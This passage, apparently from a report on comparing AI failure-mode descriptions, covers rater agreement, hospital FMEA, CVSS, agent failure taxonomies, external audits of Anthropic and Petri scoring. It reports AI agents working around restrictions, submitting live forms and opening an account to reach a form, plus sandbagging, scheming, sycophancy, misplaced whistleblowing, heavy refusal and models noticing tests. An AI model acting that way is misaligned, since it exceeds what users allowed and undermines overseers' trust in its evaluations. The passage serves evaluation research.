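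A developer that discovers a failure itself has no reason to wait, since it already knows the model version and settings. If someone outside reports the failure, the developer should still save the log on the first day, before it is routinely deleted, even though it might not send the log to anyone for months.

The follow-up may also never arrive. The Commission's draft has a field for the expected date of the next report, and other forms should include one too, so that the recipient knows when to start asking for it.

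## Whether different people describe the same failure in the same way

Two hospitals could fill in the same form about the same wrong dose, and one might label it "false information" while the other labels it "ignored a source document". A researcher who counts either label alone will conclude that only one of the hospitals has the problem. Comparing organisations is worthwhile only if different people would give the same failure roughly the same label.

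### Agreement and chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often people who label the same cases independently choose the same label. A plain percentage can mislead, because some of the agreement is due to chance. Two people who answer "no" almost every time will nearly always agree, even if they never look at the cases. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

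A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In this invented example, two auditors each read 100 transcripts from one model and 100 from another, and mark those in which the model works around a restriction. The first model rarely does so, and the second does so about half the time.

| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 1 | 46 |
| Both say no | 91 | 46 |
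| Only the first auditor says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second auditor says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| κ | 0.16 | 0.84 |

For the rare failure, each auditor says yes 5% of the time. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and both say no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which adds up to 90.5%. Then κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. The auditors agreed on only one of the nine transcripts that either of them flagged, which is a poor result despite 92% overall agreement.

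Real studies show the same pattern. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a language model and a panel of people agreed on 92.7% of yes-or-no labels, about half of which were "yes", and κ was 0.85. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of their decisions about whether to accept failure-mode labels, but κ was only 0.53 because they accepted nearly all of them. They were also checking labels someone else had written, which is easier than choosing a label from scratch.

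κ is unstable for very rare labels, since one or two cases can change it a lot. If neither person ever uses a label, the formula divides zero by zero. A useful report therefore gives the percentage, κ and how often each person used the label. People often call a κ above 0.6 "substantial", but that threshold is only a convention.

### Two hospital teams with the same worksheet

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. In 2009 each team carried out its own FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both teams identified the same main steps, and these matched what a researcher saw on the wards.

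The researchers then compared the worksheets with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, the teams had foreseen the kind of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were missed doses. Staff reported this failure more often than any other, but neither team had listed it. Anyone comparing only the two worksheets would have counted this omission as agreement.

The teams' ratings did not match the incident reports either. The teams mostly rated the failures' severity at 5 to 7 out of 10, while staff who reported similar incidents rated them as causing minor harm or none. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but staff mostly expected them about once a year.

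The gap arises partly because an FMEA team ranks the worst plausible outcome, while someone reporting an incident has seen the actual one. The teams' frequency estimates may also have been more accurate, because hospital staff report only a small share of errors. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, a reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records.

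A severity field on an AI failure-mode sheet would have the same problem unless it specified which outcome to rate. Otherwise, one person could rate the visa forms 2 and another 7, even if they agreed on everything that happened.

### Severity scores for software flaws

Companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how serious a software flaw is, which a CVE number doesn't show. A user answers eight questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

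Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four real flaws each. They agreed least on "Scope", which asks whether a flaw in one component affects things beyond that component's security boundary. For all five flaws on which the researchers checked this answer, about 60% of participants chose one option and 40% the other, which is barely more agreement than if everyone had picked at random.

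Another question is whether the attack needs a user to do something. For malicious code that runs whenever somebody visits an infected web page, 58% said yes. That is the correct answer under the official guidance, because the victim has to visit the page. Others understood the flaw but thought an ordinary visit shouldn't count as "interaction".

Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Organisations seem unlikely to agree closely on scores when individual raters often can't reproduce their own.

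The formula can also hide disagreement. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and admitted choosing an arbitrary answer to get one. A reader who saw that score would not know that the answer behind it was false.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts had found contentious, so everyday agreement is probably better than in their study. About 80% of participants still considered CVSS useful. But people can use the same number for a failure mode and still disagree about how severe it is.

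### MAST and teams of AI agents

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers failures in which several language-model agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. Its designers reported very high agreement between human experts (κ = 0.88). They reached this level by repeatedly labelling cases, comparing answers and revising the definitions, so the figure mostly measures agreement among people who already shared an understanding of the labels.

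Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They condensed MAST into four broad categories. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on sample cases, then independently labelled 536 failed runs, and could give a run more than one label.

| Category | κ among the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Agent breaks a requirement of the task | 0.70 |
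| Agent repeats itself or stops making progress | 0.37 |
| Agent carries on despite an unresolved problem | 0.72 |
| Plan, action and outcome do not match | 0.69 |

The κ here is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more people. All three annotators chose exactly the same set of labels for only 52% of runs. Four broad categories should be easier to apply than 14 narrow ones, so an auditor using MAST for the first time would probably get a κ below 0.88.

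People agree more easily about visible failures than about what a model was thinking. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 runs by AI research agents. Failures such as a code file contradicting the agent's report were easier to settle than those that required a judgement about the agent's thinking. "Submits a live form" describes a visible action, while "persistence" depends more on judging the model's thinking, because an auditor has to decide whether the model saw a restriction and chose to get around it.

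High agreement also doesn't show that a taxonomy covers every failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen failures and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The paper was comparing MAST with its own, wider taxonomy, and MAST is more detailed on coordination between agents. Still, two auditors using only MAST might give a broken software installation the same nearest label. That would raise their κ, but the label wouldn't help anyone repair the installation.

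### Cases that trained editors find hard

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth and colleagues describe four kinds of incident that are difficult even for experienced editors.

Some failures have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the faulty software began to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Two editors could reasonably disagree about whether to record a single incident or one for every family.

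Some failures repeat, as when a translation program makes the same biased mistake for thousands of people. The database's staff have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. This works only if editors agree on when two events have the same cause.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to classify consistently. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Editors won't find an injured person in this case, so whether they include it depends on whether they count damage to public debate as harm.

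In the fourth kind, the facts are missing and may never be available. To say that an AI system caused a harm, an editor has to judge what would have happened without the system, and nobody can rerun the event to check.

CSET's annotators did not always label harms the same way. Their managers revised the definitions, examples and procedures several times, which reduced the differences but did not remove them. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining variation to differences in cultural and personal experience.

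κ cannot measure the first two kinds of disagreement at all. It assumes that both people have the same list of cases in front of them, but an editor with one Dutch incident and an editor with thousands have no common list. Organisations that want to compare counts need to agree on what one incident is before they compare labels.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker began as a proof of concept, which Mylius (2025) described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm. Each rating uses a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic.

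MIT states on its page about the ratings, *Harm Taxonomy*, that the software agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. In November 2026 the page still listed the supporting article as forthcoming. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), expert reviewers first classified incidents independently, which gave a measure of human agreement. They then settled their differences, and the team used the resulting consensus labels to compare seven language models with the one the tracker was using.

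This is a good design, but "about as well" compares two different kinds of score. The software is scored against a consensus, while individual people are scored against each other. A consensus corrects many individual slips, so it is usually easier to agree with than one other person. Software that only matched the human score could therefore be somewhat less reliable than an expert.

The "negligible" level is another complication because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. A wrongful arrest, for example, would get "negligible" for environmental damage. Since most incidents involve only a few of the 13 harms, two raters could agree on most ratings without agreeing on any serious harm. The article will be most useful if it gives κ for each kind of harm and the agreement on incidents where at least one rater found harm.

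A separate study, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), makes the claim of human-level agreement plausible. In it, a language model assessed incidents in which self-driving vehicles may have injured people. The model's average agreement with human assessors (κ) was 0.69, compared with 0.56 among the humans. But the researchers had only three to six pairs of assessors on each topic, and they call the result a sanity check. MIT likewise advises readers to treat patterns in its data as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

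### What improves agreement

The weakest category in the study by Luan and colleagues was the one for agents that repeat themselves or stall. Their written guidance now includes a decision rule that an unresolved problem without repetition belongs in the other category. Similarly, without the "not covered" row on the visa-form sheet, one auditor would include the false police tip and another would leave it out.

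People also need a rule for failures that fit several labels. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model look for different kinds of mistake in other models' answers to maths problems. Half the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one kind, and the software kept only the first that matched. Depending on the order of the checks, one kind accounted for between 26% and 76% of the failures. Recording every label that fits would have avoided this dependence on order.

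Two groups of native speakers used a short definition and one example to identify the mistake of noticing a detail the answer needs and then dropping or misusing it. The groups agreed with each other at a κ of 0.66. A language model with different instructions agreed with them at less than 0.1. When Beesetty gave the same model the humans' instructions, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64. These instructions had a narrower definition, a different example and a simpler question, so it is unclear which change helped most. Everyone also saw the same example, so agreement might be lower on cases that look nothing like it.

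People in the second group marked 21 of 142 answers as "unclear", and the κ of 0.66 excludes those answers. Counting them all as "yes" would have lowered κ to 0.47. An "unknown" option is still better than a forced guess, but it raises κ partly by removing hard cases, so the number of unknowns should appear next to κ. The first group had a similar option and never used it in 179 judgements, so instructions should explain when to choose it.

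The evidence that training helps is mixed. In the CVSS study, neither years of experience nor attending an official course affected how closely people followed the official guidance, although only about a dozen people had taken each course. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read it. Putting the rule and a borderline example beside each field on a form would probably help more than an annual course.

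Subject knowledge may matter more for some fields on a sheet than for others. When three researchers tested a taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), they disagreed most about types of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong label

One of the maths problems Beesetty used was about the share of puppies with spots. The English text made clear that one man's 702 puppies had spots, and the correct answer was 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out that detail, and models that answered the translated question as written got 11%. The language model checking their answers blamed the models' reasoning in 27 of 32 cases, while the two groups of native speakers did so in only 4 and 8 cases.

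Across the whole sample, a second language model given the same original instructions agreed with the first model far more often than with the humans. A developer who used only those two models might have taken their agreement as confirmation and started retraining a model that could already read well.

Models with a common origin are especially likely to share mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four language models looked for the step where an agent went wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more than with the older models, so the researchers counted the four models as two opinions.

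Annotators can also all agree on a label and be wrong. In the study by Luan and colleagues, a fourth annotator reviewed the labels and removed "breaks a requirement of the task" from 16 runs to which the other three had all given it. The fourth annotator could also have been mistaken, and adding a fifth would not settle the matter.

A better check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. Luan and colleagues replayed each failed run up to a chosen step and intervened there. Intervening at a step their method had identified as suspicious repaired 108 of the 536 runs, compared with 20 for a random step. The method was therefore better than chance at finding steps where intervening helped, but about four in five runs still failed because either the diagnosis or the repair was wrong.

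## What external auditors gain from shared descriptions

An auditor who doubts a failure-mode label can often test it because the system is still running, an option not open to someone classifying an old news report. A shared failure-mode sheet saves the auditor from inventing a test and helps other people find the result. How much the result means depends on details that belong in the audit report, such as how much time the developer gave the auditor.

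### FMEA and the photo booth

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, brought FMEA into AI auditing. They knew of no earlier use of it to examine the ethical risks of large AI products. Their method was designed for a company's own auditors, who could interview engineers and see training data, whereas external auditors at the time could generally see only a model's outputs.

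One of their invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors establish what the booth is for, whom it could affect and what has gone wrong with similar products.
2. **Mapping:** They interview the people building it and start the FMEA. One failure mode is that the booth misses the smiles of some autistic people and of customers from cultures with other habits of smiling.
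3. **Collecting documents:** They read the model card and the datasheet, and find that more than three quarters of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing:** They choose tests by the priorities in the FMEA, try to trigger the failures on purpose and update the FMEA with the results.
5. **Reflection:** They agree on repairs with the engineers, such as training on more varied faces or leaving the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on.

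In the other example, a tool screens reports of child abuse. A child could die if the tool misses a case, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project. Both products misclassify people, but a reusable sheet on misclassification couldn't give one severity rank that suited both.

Raji and colleagues also left open the hard question of how close to equal the booth's performance has to be across groups. A sheet can define the failure, but somebody still has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

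### A finding linked to a sheet

An external auditor can use failure-mode sheets at four points in an audit. When she sets the scope, she picks the sheets that fit the product and lists any she left out. She then adapts their tests, cites the sheet numbers in her findings, and repeats the tests after the developer makes a repair.

The finding below is invented, including the product. It cites the earlier sheet for the visa forms, ASH-2026-0001.

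| Part of the finding | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | ASH-2026-0001: agent submits a live form in place of a practice form | Sheet |
| System | Office assistant 4.2 with a browser; human approval switched off | Developer; auditor checks it |
| Access | Ten working days; model's written reasoning visible; no training records | Auditor |
| Test | Copy of a live site, real internet off, practice page missing in half the runs | Sheet |
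| Result | Page missing: 14 submissions in 200 runs. Page present: none in 200 | Auditor |
| Search beyond the test | Two days with six other forms; in one run the agent opened an account to reach a form | Auditor |
| Severity | High for customers who deal with public bodies, low for those who use only internal forms | Auditor |
| Cause | Suspected: instructions do not cover a missing page | Auditor |
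| Repair | Version 4.3 has an instruction to stop and report a missing page | Developer |
| Retest | Page missing: 1 submission in 200 runs of version 4.3 | Auditor |

The sheet supplies only two rows, but without it, designing the test might have taken several of the ten days. A buyer can't learn from the sheet how this product behaves.

The zero in the results also needs care. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

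highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an auditor finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 14% after 20 runs, 1.5% after 200 and 0.15% after 2,000. Three auditors could all write "no failures found under ASH-2026-0001" after these searches, and readers could distinguish their results only if they knew the number of runs. These limits also assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who runs the same prompt 200 times may learn little about how the system will handle the next customer's prompt.

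Retests have the same problem. The agent failed in 7% of the runs with a missing page. If the auditor had repeated only 20 of those runs after the repair, she would have had a 23% chance of seeing no failures even if the repair had done nothing. One failure in 200 runs is much better evidence that the rate has fallen. But a developer who has read the sheet could train the agent to pass that exact test, so she should also test the agent on a page that loads forever or a form the sheet doesn't mention.

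### The context that evaluation reports omit

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for recording the circumstances of an evaluation. It covers the auditors' identity, the scope and methods, the auditors' access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Most of the reports it examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the kind of access the auditors had. An audit card would fit well with a failure-mode sheet, since the card describes the audit and the sheet describes the failure.

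METR's recent work on Anthropic's models illustrates why the circumstances matter. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed one part of a report Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part in November.

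| Audit | Evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

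The headline "METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims" would fit all three, but in October the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's account. They could find weak arguments in it but had little chance of finding a failure Anthropic had left out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits by AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. A grade would stop a company from presenting a quick review as a thorough one. The paper also calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation, with deep and timely access.

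Access is hard to put on a single scale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that for the November audit, METR saw training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but didn't try the models itself. In September, it had less internal data but could run its own tests. Neither audit could replace the other, so a reader needs the list of evidence as well as the grade.

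*Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor. METR did its Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest, but an unpaid auditor who offends a developer can still lose access next time.

### A dispute about "twice as fast"

The November review also shows an auditor contesting a developer's description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that people can no longer check what they are building. It publicly claimed that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

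The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

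"Not yet by a factor of 2" described the central estimate fairly but conveyed the uncertainty poorly. A reader would think the gap was comfortable. On a failure-mode sheet with a yes-or-no box for "threshold crossed", factors of 1.97 and 1.2 would both be "no", so the sheet should include the estimate and its range.

The sheet would also have to define the baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports a figure of about two, but for a different ratio. It compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks with their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team thought the pace had roughly doubled, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

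Suppose AI made research 1.2 times as fast during that earlier period and makes it 1.9 times as fast now. AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.9 compared with having no AI, but only about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2) compared with the earlier period. Two auditors could therefore agree on every measurement and still enter different numbers in a box labelled "acceleration".

METR found the gap between the public and private wording because it had read both versions, and a better public form would not have replaced that access. Outsiders now have a similar problem because they can't see all the evidence behind METR's October assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, though METR identified the conclusions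 that depended on redacted evidence.

An auditor's challenge can change a developer's text. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

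### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists the behaviours they looked for, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

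Anthropic and OpenAI did not begin with a common set of sheets. Anthropic's tests focused on behaviours such as sycophancy and help with misuse. OpenAI's tests covered whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's, resists attempts to get round its safety training, invents facts, or schemes. For many behaviours, readers therefore had only one company's definition and test.

The results on invented facts depended heavily on the definition. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one of OpenAI's tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more wrong answers. Here are two invented models with 100 questions each:

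| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 70 | 10 |
| Right answers | 18 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 40% | 44% |
| Questions without a right answer | 82% | 50% |

The cautious model looks far safer on the first percentage, about the same on the second and much worse on the third. A hospital might prefer it, but a quiz company would not. A sheet called "model gives false information" would have to specify what counts as a failure and what total to divide the failures by. OpenAI also ran the test without web browsing, which puts a model at a disadvantage if it would normally look things up.

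According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the exercise used simulated settings with some safeguards disabled. That is a reasonable way to examine a model itself, but a customer whose product has extra filters will probably see fewer harmful answers. Results also varied among OpenAI's models, so "OpenAI's models" is too broad a label for a finding. In Anthropic's tests, o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than Claude to help with misuse.

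Each company writes its own rules for its models, and these rules can be vague. In a study described on Anthropic's research blog, researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and the researchers found contradictions in the written rules they assessed. A shared sheet should define the failure without relying on any one company's rules, because otherwise the same behaviour could pass at one company and fail at another.

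Using one auditor for several developers removes some of these differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. The auditor would still need to report the access each company gave, since some may share more than others.

### Petri's scores

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, comes closer to a common set of behavioural categories. A person writes a short instruction for a scenario. An "auditor" model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any tool results. A "judge" model scores the transcript on several dimensions. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports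 initial tests on 14 models.

A Petri dimension is broader than a failure-mode sheet because it gives the judge a type of behaviour to rate in any setting, while a sheet ties the behaviour to particular conditions. In Anthropic's early tests, for example, some models tried to blow the whistle on companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. An auditor who sees only a high whistleblowing score can't tell whether the model reports serious fraud or fails to distinguish fraud from harmless acts.

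The tool's search methods affect the scores too. Anthropic explains that the auditor model can rewind a conversation to try another approach, or "prefill" the other model's reply by writing its beginning. If each approach has a 5% chance of producing a failure, ten approaches have a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Rewinding often helps an auditor find failures, but she shouldn't report the 40% as the rate customers will see. If a company's interface doesn't allow prefilling, its models face an easier test.

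Petri 2.0 keeps more of the conditions the same. Online notes titled *Petri* describe a fixed set of 362 scenarios, with three judge models from different companies scoring every transcript. Using judges from several companies reduces the effect on the results if one judge scores related models too generously. Scores are averaged over all the judges and scenarios, and lower is better on the six main dimensions.

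Averages can hide the failures an auditor most wants to find. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, a model that scores 1 in four scenarios and 0 in the other 358 averages about 0.01. A model that scores 0.05 everywhere looks almost five times as bad, even if its worst behaviour is mild flattery and the first model helped to make a weapon four times. An audit report should give the worst transcripts alongside the average.

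HackerNoon calls Petri's judging inherently subjective and advises users to adapt the dimensions and read the transcripts themselves. This is sensible for an auditor investigating one product, and it would also help with the disagreements between raters covered in the previous section. But two auditors who adapt "deception" differently can no longer compare their scores. They could keep the standard dimensions for comparison, add their own under new names, and record the version of each.

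### When the list becomes the audit

Checking a standard list of failures can leave an auditor no time to look for others. If she has ten days and each of 20 sheets takes half a day, the list takes up the whole audit. The developer will also have read the sheets and fixed those failures first, which is good for customers but makes a clean result less informative about the rest of the system.

Raji and colleagues noted that people can apply aviation checklists without considering the context. They recommended basing checklists on real failures and avoiding yes-or-no questions. For an office assistant, an auditor can answer "Does the agent submit live forms?" with a tick, but has to describe a search to answer "How did you look for actions outside the task, and what did you find?"

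The best reply to the objection is that auditors without a list also miss things, including obvious ones. A list drawn from past incidents would have reminded the two hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study to include missed doses. Checklists can also improve the conditions of an audit. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI while evaluating GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

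Different tools suit listed tests and open-ended searches. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, another free auditing program, is meant for comparative scoring, and its documentation describes Petri as suited to discovery. Petri reduces the work of a wide search, but people still have to think of good scenarios. IT Brief New Zealand also notes that models may detect a test and behave differently.

An audit contract could reserve perhaps a third of the time for searching without the sheets. The auditor would report how she spent that time even if she found nothing, and write a new sheet for anything she found. In the invented audit, she would write one about the agent opening an account to reach a form. Editors could also compare the list of sheets with real incidents to look for gaps, as researchers have done for a security benchmark.

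A trial could measure how much failure-mode sheets narrow an auditor's search. Two teams would audit the same system for the same number of days, but only one would have the sheets. The organisers would then count the failures each team found that were not on any sheet.

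## Whether failure descriptions in model and system cards can be compared

A company choosing between two AI models can seldom audit either, so it has to rely on the cards their developers publish. If both developers report how often their models deceive users, the company needs to know whether both developers counted the same behaviour as deception.

### From a short label to 319 pages

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document about a model's intended use, test data and ethical issues. At the time, developers built most models for a single purpose. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces how the largest developers turned the card into a public argument for releasing a model. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI gave examples of possible harm and admitted that some safeguards were brittle. It added a scorecard to its GPT-4o card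 and rated the overall risk "medium" because that was the highest score in any category. In its 124-page Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic explained that it had added protections because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and a regular reviewer of such cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Google's cards are much shorter. The Gemini 2.5 card has 17 pages, with two on safety evaluations and eight on frontier risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reports that Google at first released that model without a card and said one was "forthcoming".

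The long cards describe failures in several chapters. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's Claude 4 card has headings such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), "sycophancy" and "high-agency behavior". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on robustness, hallucinations and alignment. Someone looking for the failure behind the visa forms would probably try "high-agency behavior" in Anthropic's card and "Obeying Restrictions" in OpenAI's.

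### Model cards on Hugging Face

Unlike these, most model cards describe no risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, the 14% mentioned earlier, but in 52,983 of those the developer had left only the site's template text. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risk.

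GPT-4o extracted the risks from these cards and rewrote them in a standard form. On a sample of 50 cards, its results agreed with human annotations 90% of the time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had a catalogue of 2,863 risks. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven MIT domains three times, and the researchers kept a label only if it came up at least twice. These labels matched human ones for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

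Rao and colleagues then compared all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, including duplicates, with 967 risks from researchers' publications and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| MIT domain | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or technical failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
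| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two domains, and its 40% is what remains after subtracting the other researchers' figures from 100%.

The biggest gap in developers' risk descriptions was malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", but that is too vague to be of much use. A better entry would describe a situation, such as the real case in which someone used deepfake videos to scam immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues want every risk description to include at least the situation and context in which harm could occur.

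The percentages don't prove that developers overlooked these risks. A developer describes one model, while the incident database depends on what journalists choose to cover, and they are more likely to report a scam than a model that misreads blurry photographs. The catalogue also leaves out anything added since July 2024 and cards that companies publish only on their own sites. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of both the developers' risks and the incidents, so the catalogue is of little use to a developer worried about agents that exceed their instructions.

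The share of cards with a risk section also fell from 17% to 14% between 2022 and 2024, and the average length of the original sections fell from 883 characters to 760, roughly a paragraph. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a smaller sample of 100 cards. Technical categories appeared in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

### Drafting risk sections automatically

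RiskRAG, a tool by some of the same researchers, drafts the missing section for the developer to edit. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for the model cards and past incidents whose descriptions most resemble the new model's.
2. GPT-4o extracts the risks, rewrites them in a common form and drops those that don't fit the new model.
3. Another program suggests four likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches the risks to them.
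4. RiskRAG adds safeguards from the similar cards. It ranks a risk higher if it affects more of the uses or has already led to an incident.

Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG's search and extraction on popular models whose developers had written risk sections. With the settings they chose, RiskRAG found 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched one of those risks. The researchers checked ten models by hand and found that most of the extra suggestions were relevant risks the developers had left out. RiskRAG also made mistakes, such as warning that a model that could not create images might create misleading ones.

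Fifty developers then used both a RiskRAG report and an ordinary card to write an email asking for permission to use a model in hiring. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG higher for its range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08), and 74% preferred it. Its advantages in relevance to the task and ease of understanding were not statistically significant.

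In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models, read a report on the risks and could then change their minds. Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading RiskRAG's reports. Between 58% and 70% of each group preferred these reports to the ordinary cards. The researchers deliberately paired models of similar quality, so the study couldn't show whether RiskRAG helped anyone choose a safer model.

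RiskRAG's standard wording would make cards easier to compare, but two cards could contain the same sentence even if nobody had tested either model. Each drafted risk should therefore have a label such as "found in tests" or "suggested by similar models".

### Deception in three developers' documents

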